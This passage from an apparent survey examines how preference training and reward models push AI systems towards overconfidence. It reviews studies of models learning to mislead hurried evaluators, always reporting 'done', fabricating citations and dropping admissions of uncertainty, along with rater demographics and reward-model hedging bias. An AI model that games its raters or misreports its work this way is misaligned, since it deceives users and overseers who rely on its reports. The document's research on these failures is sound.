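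They call this case unrealistic because the rater would need to know the agent's habits and revise the belief whenever training changed them. A rater whose belief stays fixed while the agent changes gives the wrong incentive, however sceptical the rater is. If the rater believes "done" with probability b, candid reporting earns 0.6 × b and always saying "done" earns b. Lowering b reduces both rewards by the same proportion, so candid reporting never earns more. A separate reward model makes the delay worse because it preserves the beliefs raters held when they judged an earlier model and doesn't change until the next round of ratings.

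The belief b may also depend on how the agent words its report. Crowdworkers miss more errors in assertive text, so saying "done" more confidently might raise b even if the work is the same.

Scepticism makes checks more effective. With a penalty of 1, the share of false claims that checks must catch is b / (1 + b), which falls from 0.44 when b is 0.8 to 0.23 when b is 0.3.

But it also denies honest agents part of their credit. When b is 0.6, a real success worth 1 earns only 0.6. Suppose the agent could attach proof that the rater fully believes, but the added time and clutter reduced the run's value by 0.1. A proved success would earn 0.9, so training would favour proof even though it lowers the run's true value from 1 to 0.9. This is overjustification, and another of Lang and colleagues' examples works the same way. A successful installation normally leaves no message, and a rater who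 distrusts silence trains the agent to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. Whether overjustification counts as a fault depends on what true value includes. A user with a lot at stake might think proof is worth the loss of 0.1.

### Training against hurried raters

Raters may also have all the evidence in front of them but too little time to go through it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with human evaluators and two tasks. In the first, the model answered questions from the QuALITY dataset, each about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems from the APPS benchmark. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because several people without a time limit had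 determined the QuALITY answers, and the APPS problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

The researchers fine-tuned a model for each task and then trained it further with PPO. For question answering they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in this task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

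Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Both groups saw outputs from before and after PPO, for 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
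|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed. For question answering with the general reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape trained models, reports a change of −1.8 points. The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so harder questions can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

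The evaluators remained careful. They used their full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after PPO. When Wen and colleagues kept the training method the same but rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model's wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause.

The question-answering results face a serious objection, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that neither reward model received the passage. Each received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it had no way to reward correctness. The model in training received the passage cut to roughly a tenth of its usual length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained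 enough information to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

They then fixed the setup for the general reward. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the original decline depended on more than the missing text.

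Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argued that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document, and that many developers cut long texts to save computing power.

Given this objection, the experiment is evidence about an extreme case of the partial view that Lang and colleagues describe, because its reward model never sees the passage. Training against that reward model had the effect one would expect from their theorem, and the effect even carried over to people who had the passage in front of them. But the experiment can't show how often ordinary preference training puts a reward model in that position, and the repaired version suggests that a model with access to the facts may gain more reward by being right.

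Chandna and colleagues' critique didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers, 28 per cent of the total, had become more convincing. It also left the programming result largely intact. The programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which could have influenced the programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The result shows what happens when a model trains against a hurried rater's checks, although the training reward used no human ratings.

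### Citations that nobody looks up

A citation is easy to check, but a rater with many answers to review may not check it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models at several stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8 per cent in base models and 56.7 per cent after post-training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models overall.

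One would expect this if raters rewarded citations without looking them up. Naboulsi also trained a preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

Naboulsi's other prediction, that fabrication would rise most where the incentive for it was greatest if reward drives it, failed. A simpler explanation also fits the main result. Post-trained models follow instructions, so they supply sources when asked. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well, so the increase can't all be attributed to preference training. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause, and that settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

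### Ratings given after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward by delaying the rating. Its main setting is an online shop with three products. The customer has a requirement, such as an 8K screen, but must ask an assistant about it. The assistant can see a table of the products' features. Usually, the rating comes at the end of the conversation. In the alternative, it comes after the customer has decided whether to buy and found out whether the purchase meets the requirement.

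Liang and colleagues trained assistants on ratings from a language model that played the customer, with no human raters at that stage. Training on immediate ratings raised the simulated customers' satisfaction but lowered the real value of their purchases. Training on ratings given in hindsight raised both.

They then had 200 people shop with the help of two trained assistants. Each participant gave one rating before learning the outcome and another afterwards. True utility was 0 if the participant bought nothing, −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement, and otherwise a positive number up to 1, with better prices scoring higher.

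| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome. Those ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to choose the better assistant, even though people who shopped with the other one were on average worse off than if they had bought nothing.

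The same group measured the false claims directly in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They controlled what information the assistant had about the feature the customer wanted. The test always used the cheapest product, where the incentive for a false "yes" is strongest. They then counted how often the assistant said the product had the feature, before and after training on immediate satisfaction.

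| What the assistant's information showed | Said "yes" before training | Said "yes" after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the assistant had no information, it said so 62.3 per cent of the time before training and only 9.7 per cent of the time afterwards. This behaviour is close to that of the agent that always says "done". Because the comparison is between the same model before and after training, it is strong evidence that rewarding immediate satisfaction can remove admissions of uncertainty. The researchers also estimated the model's internal probabilities and concluded that training had changed what it claimed more than what it registered as true. But the customer was simulated and the shop was designed to reward false claims, so the size of the effect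 is weak evidence about assistants trained on ordinary human ratings.

Ratings made in hindsight also miss some false claims. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't penalise an assistant that had wrongly told them a product lacked the feature. Many outcomes also become known only months after the rater has finished, or never. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome, as they did in training. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to mislead, as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer.

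If raters can't see an outcome, developers could try to work out what the raters believed had happened. Lang and Forré propose crediting each rating to the behaviour that the rater thought had taken place. If people praised the robot hand because they believed it had grasped the ball, their praise is evidence that they value grasping, and training should reward that. Lang and colleagues tried a simple form of this on two simulated installation tasks, each with two settings. Accounting for the rater's beliefs produced the truly best policy in three of the four cases, one of them by luck, whereas standard training found it in none. The researchers knew their simulated rater's beliefs exactly, which is never possible with a person. Even with that knowledge, ratings may not reveal everything the rater values. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages,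 so no number of comparisons can show how much the rater would mind the suppression.

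## Who the raters are and whether it matters

A few dozen contractors and crowdworkers supplied most of the ratings behind the first well-documented chat assistants. If some groups dislike admitted doubt more than others do, the choice of raters would affect how confident a model sounds, and a company could partly correct overstated confidence by recruiting different raters. Researchers have found that groups of raters differ in what they like, but haven't measured whether they differ in how they rate doubt.

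### A few dozen people

The best-documented raters are those who worked on InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and about nine in ten had a degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American at 17 per cent. Here 22 per cent is only about four people, and the contractors who didn't answer may have differed from those who did.

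In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) surveyed 21 raters and found they were more likely to be White and American. The mix of raters can therefore differ a lot between two projects at the same company.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset depended on even fewer people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80 per cent of the data. A habit shared by a handful of them could look like a general preference in the data.

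Two later datasets, PRISM (2024) and Community Alignment (2025), were meant to cover a broader range of people and values. Both asked raters to start conversations about values. PRISM's raters ranked answers from four different models at each turn, while Community Alignment's chose among four answers from the same model. Community Alignment also recorded each rater's country, age, gender, education and politics, so researchers can compare groups.

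### Screening and instructions

OpenAI screened applicants for the rating work. Ouyang and colleagues labelled a set of texts themselves, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. They aimed for at least 75 per cent agreement on both, but treated this as a guide. They also scored candidates' own answers to delicate prompts. They could not legally select contractors by demographic group, but they asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech for.

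Screening of this kind favours people who judge as the researchers do. If the researchers disliked needless hedging, candidates who shared that taste were slightly more likely to be hired, wherever they lived. The ratings may then reflect the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'.

Bai and colleagues judged their most prolific crowdworkers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and did not screen for agreement. They later found that the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

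Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on which raters they hired. They recruited a second group from the same vendors, but did not give them the screening test. These raters also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3, and they agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the screened group. The researchers also divided raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the left-out raters 69.6 per cent of the time, slightly below the 72.4 per cent for raters whose choices were used in training.

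Swapping one contractor for another from the same pool therefore made little difference overall. But these tests could easily miss a disagreement about hedging. In the four datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched, only about one text in twenty contained a weakener, so two groups could rate expressions of doubt quite differently and still agree on most pairs. The tests also don't show how people those vendors would never have recruited would rate the texts.

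The instructions may matter as much as the people. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labeling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Under the training instructions, a conscientious rater from any country might prefer a useful-looking answer with a doubtful claim to a cautious one. The evaluation instructions also include an example where hedging is a mistake. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise rather than reply "It's not totally clear". Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. They presume this is why their models became somewhat more honest.

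No set of instructions settles every case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A rater might value accuracy, referral to a doctor and reducing the user's anxiety, and still have to decide which comes first. Someone who puts reducing anxiety first could choose an answer that opens "You are healthy for sure!" Two raters of the same age and nationality could easily disagree about which should come first.

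### What companies disclose now

Companies have since published less about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, found no further information about the raters for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and that who these workers are is one of the field's open questions.

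His account of the trade suggests why outsiders know so little. A developer typically buys the data from a vendor, agrees with the vendor on detailed instructions, and receives the data in weekly batches. In a smaller contract, deliveries run for about six weeks. Leading developers treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so they have a reason to keep the details private. Language models now supply part of the feedback too, so the contractors of 2022 may be a poor guide to today's raters.

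### Which preferences differ between groups

Movva and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of groups by applying their feature analysis to Community Alignment. For each of 31 features, they fitted two regressions to predict raters' choices. One gave the feature the same weight for all raters, and the other let the weight differ between groups, such as men and women. They then used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the second regression fitted the choices better than its extra flexibility alone would explain. Testing many features produces some false alarms, so they tightened the significance threshold.

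| Rater characteristic | Features whose effect differed between groups |
|---|---|
| Age | Prose instead of lists |
| Country | Prose without an outline or letter template; traditional, cautious choices; gradual preparation; sustainability; technology |
| Education | Prose instead of lists; direct, practical answers; cultural or spiritual reflections; technology |
| Gender | Prose instead of lists; well-being and relaxation |
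| Politics | Cultural or spiritual reflections; sustainability; community; technology; food |

Eleven of the 31 features appear at least once. They concern format, values, subject matter and, for education, directness. None concerns expressing uncertainty.

Directness comes closest, but here it means giving practical suggestions instead of turning the question into an ethical or social critique. A direct answer can still express doubt, as in "Take the night train, though I'm not sure it runs in winter." The "cautious" choices in the country row are cautious actions, such as following official advice, which a model can recommend with complete confidence.

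None of the 31 features measured doubt, so its absence from the table doesn't show that groups agree about it. One model wrote all four answers in each comparison, with instructions to express diverse values, so the answers differed more in content than in style. The nearest available feature is making the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances. It didn't vary significantly with any of the five characteristics, but a model can give conditional advice, such as "it depends on your budget", without being unsure of any fact.

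PRISM would be a better dataset for this question because its responses differ in whether they express uncertainty. On average, its raters penalised responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering. But Movva and colleagues ran their demographic tests only on Community Alignment, so whether that penalty varies with raters' backgrounds remains untested.

The table also doesn't show how large the differences are. The researchers report only how unlikely each result would be by chance, and a likelihood-ratio test on a large dataset can detect a difference too small to matter.

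### How much background explains

A much larger survey suggests that age, at least, makes a noticeable difference. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chat with two anonymous models at once and say which was better. Among the 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

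Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in taste, or chance alone, could move one of them several places. All three researchers also work for Prolific, which recruits study participants and so has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. But neither point explains why age had about twice the effect of politics or ethnicity, so the age difference is probably real.

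It may have nothing to do with doubt, since the models differed in many ways at once. The survey's most relevant question was about trust, ethics and safety, which covered reliability and transparency. Participants called 65 per cent of those comparisons a tie, against 10 per cent when they picked an overall winner. Most people evidently couldn't tell from an ordinary conversation which of two models was more trustworthy, or didn't think there was a difference.

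The opposing view is that raters' backgrounds explain little once one allows for differences between individuals. There is indirect evidence for this from the earlier summarisation project. Ouyang and colleagues note that researchers there agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, even though they shared a profession and a project. Many of the disagreements may have been over close calls, however.

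Movva and colleagues measured individual differences by giving each Community Alignment rater a personal weight for each feature. Raters differed most over prose and lists. The average rater disliked prose, with a weight of −0.37, but the standard deviation between raters was 0.42, and the researchers estimate that 18 per cent of raters preferred it. For direct, practical answers, the average weight was +0.39 and the standard deviation was 0.22. If the weights follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, only about 4 per cent of raters would prefer the less direct answer.

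Measuring how much of this variation raters' backgrounds explain would require putting individual and group differences into the same model and seeing how much the individual spread shrinks. Movva and colleagues estimated the two in separate models. HUMAINE collected only about five judgements per participant, too few to estimate anyone's personal taste. So neither study can settle the disagreement for formatting, let alone for expressions of doubt.

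### The same hedge in two languages

Studies that compare languages test more directly how people read hedges. Earlier studies of whether people rely on hedged answers, including the one by Zhou and colleagues, used English-speaking participants. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the experiment with bilingual people, 45 each for French, German and Japanese. Each participant chose whether to rely on the assistant or look the answer up for 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language.

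French and German weakeners had much the same effect as English ones. Participants were more likely to rely on Japanese answers whatever the marker, even when it signalled doubt. They relied on strengthened Japanese answers 79 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 66 per cent for strengthened English answers across all the bilingual groups.

Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so a Japanese listener may learn less from "I think" about how sure the speaker is. The models also hedged more in Japanese. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to include a marker of certainty or doubt, it chose a marker of doubt in 59 per cent of its Japanese answers and only about 4 per cent of its English ones. Participants discounted the extra hedges, so the hedges didn't protect them.

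Because the same people took part in both languages, differences in age, education or personality can't explain the result. People evidently interpret a hedge by the conventions of the language it appears in. A company studying how its raters judge expressions of doubt might therefore learn more from the language of each conversation than from each rater's nationality.

More than 96 per cent of the InstructGPT dataset was in English, but most of the contractors who answered the survey came from countries where English is not the main first language. When rating responses, they may have judged hedges by the conventions of English, another language, or a mixture. Ouyang and colleagues did not examine which.

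Rathi and colleagues measured reliance, and it isn't obvious how reliance relates to ratings. Raters who hear a hedge as ordinary politeness have little reason to mark it down, so Japanese ratings might penalise doubt less. But these raters also have little reason to care whether hedges appear on right or wrong answers, so a model trained on their choices could hedge often without indicating which answers are likely to be wrong. A direct test would have bilingual raters choose between hedged and plain versions of right and wrong answers in each language.

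### How pooling turns a majority into a rule

Suppose that groups do differ in their attitude to doubt. Standard preference training puts all the labels into one dataset and fits one reward model, which has no way of knowing who made which choice. In this invented example, two groups choose between a plain and a hedged version of the same answer:

| | Share of labels | Chooses the plain version |
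|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Group 2 | 30% | 30% |
| Pooled | 100% | 58% |

Across both groups, raters choose the plain version 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A reward model that learns this rate exactly scores the plain version ln(0.58 / 0.42), or 0.32, higher than the hedged one. If the language model starts out using both versions equally often, the ideal solution of preference training raises the plain version's share to 72 per cent when β, the strength of the push towards reward, is 3, and to 96 per cent when β is 10. In the latter case, members of the second group, most of whom wanted the hedge, see it only 4 per cent of the time.

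Buyl and colleagues warn that relying on a single correct label for each comparison risks a "tyranny of the majority". But the outcome depends on how many labels each group supplies and how consistently it chooses, so a more consistent minority can prevail. If one group supplies 60 per cent of the labels but picks the plain version only 55 per cent of the time, and the other group picks the hedged version 90 per cent of the time, the plain version wins 37 per cent of the pooled comparisons. When 20 crowdworkers supply 80 per cent of the labels, as in HH-RLHF, they can outvote any number of occasional contributors.

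Groups of raters sometimes disagree about which of two answers or models is better. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) estimates how often two randomly drawn groups prefer different models in the same pair, and reports substantial disagreement on LMArena. Those votes concern whole models, so they don't show that the groups disagree about how much doubt an answer should express.

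A developer could give the two groups in the table equal weight. The plain version would then win half the comparisons, and the reward model would learn to score both versions equally, which matches neither group's preference. Separate rewards for each group would solve this for the choice between prose and lists, where the right answer is whatever the reader likes. But whether an answer should be hedged depends on how likely it is to be wrong, so a user who dislikes hedges still needs to know when the model may be mistaken about a drug dose.

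### Tired raters and changing standards

Fatigue can also change a person's ratings. Someone who checks every date at the start of a long shift may check none by the end. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, 70 of them with right answers, raters chose the hedged version only when they spotted an error. If fresh raters spot 80 per cent of the errors, they choose the plain version 76 times. If fatigue halves that rate to 40 per cent, they choose it 88 times. The ratings would shift towards unearned confidence even though the raters' backgrounds and opinions of hedging had stayed the same.

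Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what such shifts would do to a reward model. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in an altered state, and that state raises their probability of choosing one answer by δ, then

pooled probability = normal probability + f × δ

If f is 20 per cent and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward gap grows from 0 to about 0.12. When β is 10, that gap alone would raise the favoured answer's share from 50 to 77 per cent. Collecting more labels doesn't remove the shift if the conditions that caused it persist.

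Shared working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Suppose 1,000 raters work in teams of 200, and teammates' judgements have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the 1,000 raters would provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the correlation and the values of f and δ for illustration rather than taking them from real preference data.

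Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it. The evidence that annotation work can cause psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people look at violent and abusive material for long periods. They acknowledge having little direct evidence about people who rank model answers. They also predict that strained raters will favour emotional validation, which is a different fault from overstated confidence. The link between fatigue and missed errors in the example above is plausible, but they did not study it.

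There is little direct evidence about fatigue in preference raters, and Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences as an open question. In the InstructGPT satisfaction survey, about a third of the 19 respondents found the task repetitive, a slightly larger share did not, and all had a clear idea of what to do. Ouyang and colleagues report that their instructions changed during the project as they gave feedback and clarified what they wanted to measure. A contractor could therefore have judged the same pair differently in different months for reasons unrelated to fatigue. Ouyang and colleagues don't say how much the labels changed as a result.

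Fatigue, new instructions and fixed group traits would affect the data differently. A fixed trait should produce a steady difference between raters over time. Fatigue should make each rater's choices drift within a session and return to normal after a break, while new instructions should shift many raters' choices at about the same time. Telling these effects apart requires a record of who made each choice and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but less reliably identify the rater, and seldom record breaks, workload or what the person had read beforehand.

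## How reward models score confidence

An open reward model is easier to test than a human rater. A researcher can have it score the same answer with and without a hedge. Any difference between the scores must come from the hedge, because nothing else changed.

### An early measurement

OpenAssistant, an open-source chat project, trained a reward model on the four datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched for weakeners. Zhou and colleagues gave this model 183 questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each followed by one of 30 common openings to an answer, such as the weakener "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

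Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the reward model's gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened openings implies a 99.7 per cent chance that a rater would pick the plain one. The raters' choices in those datasets imply a gap of only 0.18. So the reward model ranked the three kinds of wording in the same order as the raters, but its gap between plain and weakened openings was about thirty times too large.

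Part of the excess probably comes from the test, because "I think it's" is a fragment without an answer and the training pairs are unlikely to have contained many texts like it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, later gave the same OpenAssistant model complete answers. When both answers were wrong, the plain one outscored the hedged one in 61 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. If the typical gap were nearly 6 points, the plain answer should have won almost every time. The early figures are therefore good evidence of the bias's direction but not of its size.

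### The same answer with a different number

Leng and colleagues tested how reward models score numerical confidence ratings, rather than confident wording. They used RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models with 2,985 prompts, each with a better answer (chosen) and a worse one (rejected). They put an instruction before each prompt to end the answer with a confidence rating from 0 to 10, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the existing answers. They drew the ratings at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

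The answers were compared in four arrangements, one without confidence scores. The table gives the counts for two models. ArmoRM is an ordinary reward model. Tulu 2 is a chat model trained with DPO, so its reward score has to be calculated from how much more likely that training made an answer.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected answer, no scores | chosen 2,737, rejected 231 | chosen 2,240, rejected 745 |
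| Chosen answer with low score against rejected answer with high score | chosen 1,198, rejected 1,754 | chosen 1,922, rejected 1,063 |
| Chosen answer, high against low score | high 2,884, low 89 | high 1,780, low 1,205 |
| Rejected answer, high against low score | high 2,598, low 374 | high 1,755, low 1,222 |

Without confidence scores, ArmoRM ranked the chosen answer higher 92 per cent of the time. This fell to 41 per cent when the chosen answer ended with a low score and the rejected answer with a high one. The scores were random digits, yet they often outweighed differences in quality between the answers. Tulu 2's rate fell much less, from 75 to 64 per cent.

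Comparisons between identical answers isolate the effect of the confidence score, but the results need careful interpretation. A reward model is right to prefer "Confidence: 9" after a good answer. Rejected answers are the real test, but "rejected" means only that the other answer was better. In one of Leng and colleagues' examples, the rejected answer to "How do I detail a car?" gives a serviceable account of washing, vacuuming and waxing, followed by "Confidence: 2". A reader might reasonably think that 8 suited it better.

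The reward models' preference for high confidence scores depended little on the quality of the answer. Leng and colleagues tested fifteen models, and all of them favoured high scores on both chosen and rejected answers. On average, the high score won 86 per cent of the comparisons on chosen answers and 81 per cent on rejected ones. Those figures would be far apart if the models rewarded confidence only when the quality of the answer justified it. In ten of the fifteen models, a rejected answer with a high score beat a chosen answer with a low score more than half the time.

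To check whether their instruction was influencing the results, the researchers repeated the test without it, leaving only "Confidence: 8" at the end. The bias shrank in most models. The average win rate of the high confidence score fell to 69 per cent on chosen answers and 64 per cent on rejected ones. ArmoRM's preference for high scores on rejected answers almost vanished, dropping from 87 to 53 per cent, and StableLM 2 switched to favouring low scores. Chosen answers with low scores now beat rejected answers with high scores in all fifteen models.

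The large reversals occur only when the prompt explains the confidence scale. Models normally state a number in response to such prompts, so the result still matters in practice, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, in which nobody asks for a rating.

### Right and wrong answers, with and without doubt

Fein and colleagues avoided the ambiguity of "rejected" by using questions with known answers. They drew on four datasets covering arithmetic, general knowledge and academic subjects, and compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a reward model capable of doing the task should score the four possible answers in this order:

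plain right ≥ hedged right ≥ hedged wrong ≥ plain wrong

The order requires a hedge to lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. A reward model that always deducts points for hedging cannot satisfy it. Suppose a right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one earns 0, and a hedge always deducts 3. A hedged right answer then scores −1 and a hedged wrong one −3, so a plain wrong answer, at 0, outscores both.

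A reward model that lowers the score of every hedged answer by the same amount gives a language model no reason to hedge, however unsure it is. If a right answer scores 2, a wrong answer scores 0, and hedging subtracts 3 from either, a language model that is right with probability p averages 2p when it answers plainly and 2p − 3 when it hedges. If hedging instead subtracted 1 from a right answer's score and added 1 to a wrong answer's, a hedged answer would always score 1, so hedging would give the higher average whenever p was below one half.

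The scores from the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested look more like the flat deduction. Three of the models are from the Skywork family, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when they tested it. The other two come from the research institute AllenAI and from OpenAssistant.

| Reward model | Drop in accuracy when the right answer has a hedge (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer (range over four datasets) | Correlation between preferred confidence and correctness |
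|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 27–39% | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2–10% | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3–24% | 0.18 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 6–63% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 1–10% | 0.35 |

A reward model's accuracy is how often it scores a right answer above a wrong one. Adding a hedge to the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the arithmetic questions, all five models scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one more than half the time. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, did so nearly three-quarters of the time.

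When both answers were wrong, hedging should have raised an answer's score, but it almost always lowered it. The only exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong options, where the hedged answer scored higher 63 per cent of the time. With the same model, the hedged answer scored higher in only 6 per cent of the arithmetic cases, so the model's treatment of doubt varies greatly with the subject.

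Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models penalise hedging less on questions they cannot solve, by separating the questions on which a model had ranked the plain answers correctly from those on which it hadn't. On arithmetic, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version every time in both groups. Most of the newer models penalised hedging slightly less on questions they got wrong, but usually still favoured the plain version by a wide margin.

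The OpenAssistant model has the smallest penalty, but it is also much older and weaker than the others. In a separate arithmetic test, it picked right solutions over wrong ones 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance, so adding a hedge could do little to lower its accuracy.

Length may also affect the scores. The hedge adds seven words, and in the same study most of the newer models gave wordy answers lower scores. When Fein and colleagues had correct solutions to arithmetic problems rewritten from an average of 171 words to 477, the share that AllenAI's model scored above wrong solutions fell from 81 to 56 per cent. For the OpenAssistant model, which also has the mildest hedge penalty, the share rose from 50 to 84 per cent. Seven words seem unlikely to account for a drop of 20 or 30 points, but comparing the hedge with a neutral phrase of the same length would settle the question.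 The experiment also tested only one hedge, and "probably" might lower scores less.

The last column of the table comes from a different test, closer to the one with confidence scores. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answer for each question and recorded which label gave the highest score. They used words because some reward models favoured particular numbers on a scale. They then correlated the preferred label with whether the reward model could pick out the right answer unaided. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model favoured higher confidence on exactly the questions it could solve, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The highest correlation before any correction was 0.35.

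Skywork-Llama-8B achieved that best result even though it had the second-largest penalty for worded hedges. A reward model can therefore score confidence labels fairly sensibly and still penalize "I'm not entirely sure" almost every time, which is a larger problem that a developer would miss by checking only the labels.

These findings cover only open models and questions with checkable answers. The reward models behind the leading commercial assistants are not public, and Fein and colleagues did not examine whether a language model trained on these scores learns the bias.

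### Where the preference comes from

The simplest explanation, that reward models copy their raters, cannot fully explain how they treat confidence scores. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain neither prompts that ask for a score nor answers that give one. Hardly any rater can have chosen "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 2", so the reward models must be extrapolating from something else.

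Reward models could favor high confidence scores because, before they saw any ratings, they learned from ordinary text in which nine out of ten tends to accompany something good. This explanation fits the finding that the bias was strongest when the prompt defined a high number as meaning an accurate or helpful answer.

Reward models may instead have learned to favour high confidence scores by generalising from human ratings. Raters strongly penalise refusals and evasions, and "Confidence: 1" looks like an admission that the answer is no use. If so, the preference for high scores would come from the raters' dislike of unhelpful answers, which the reward model has extended to low confidence scores. One could test this by removing refusals and hedged answers from a preference dataset, training a new reward model on the rest, and checking whether it still favoured high scores.

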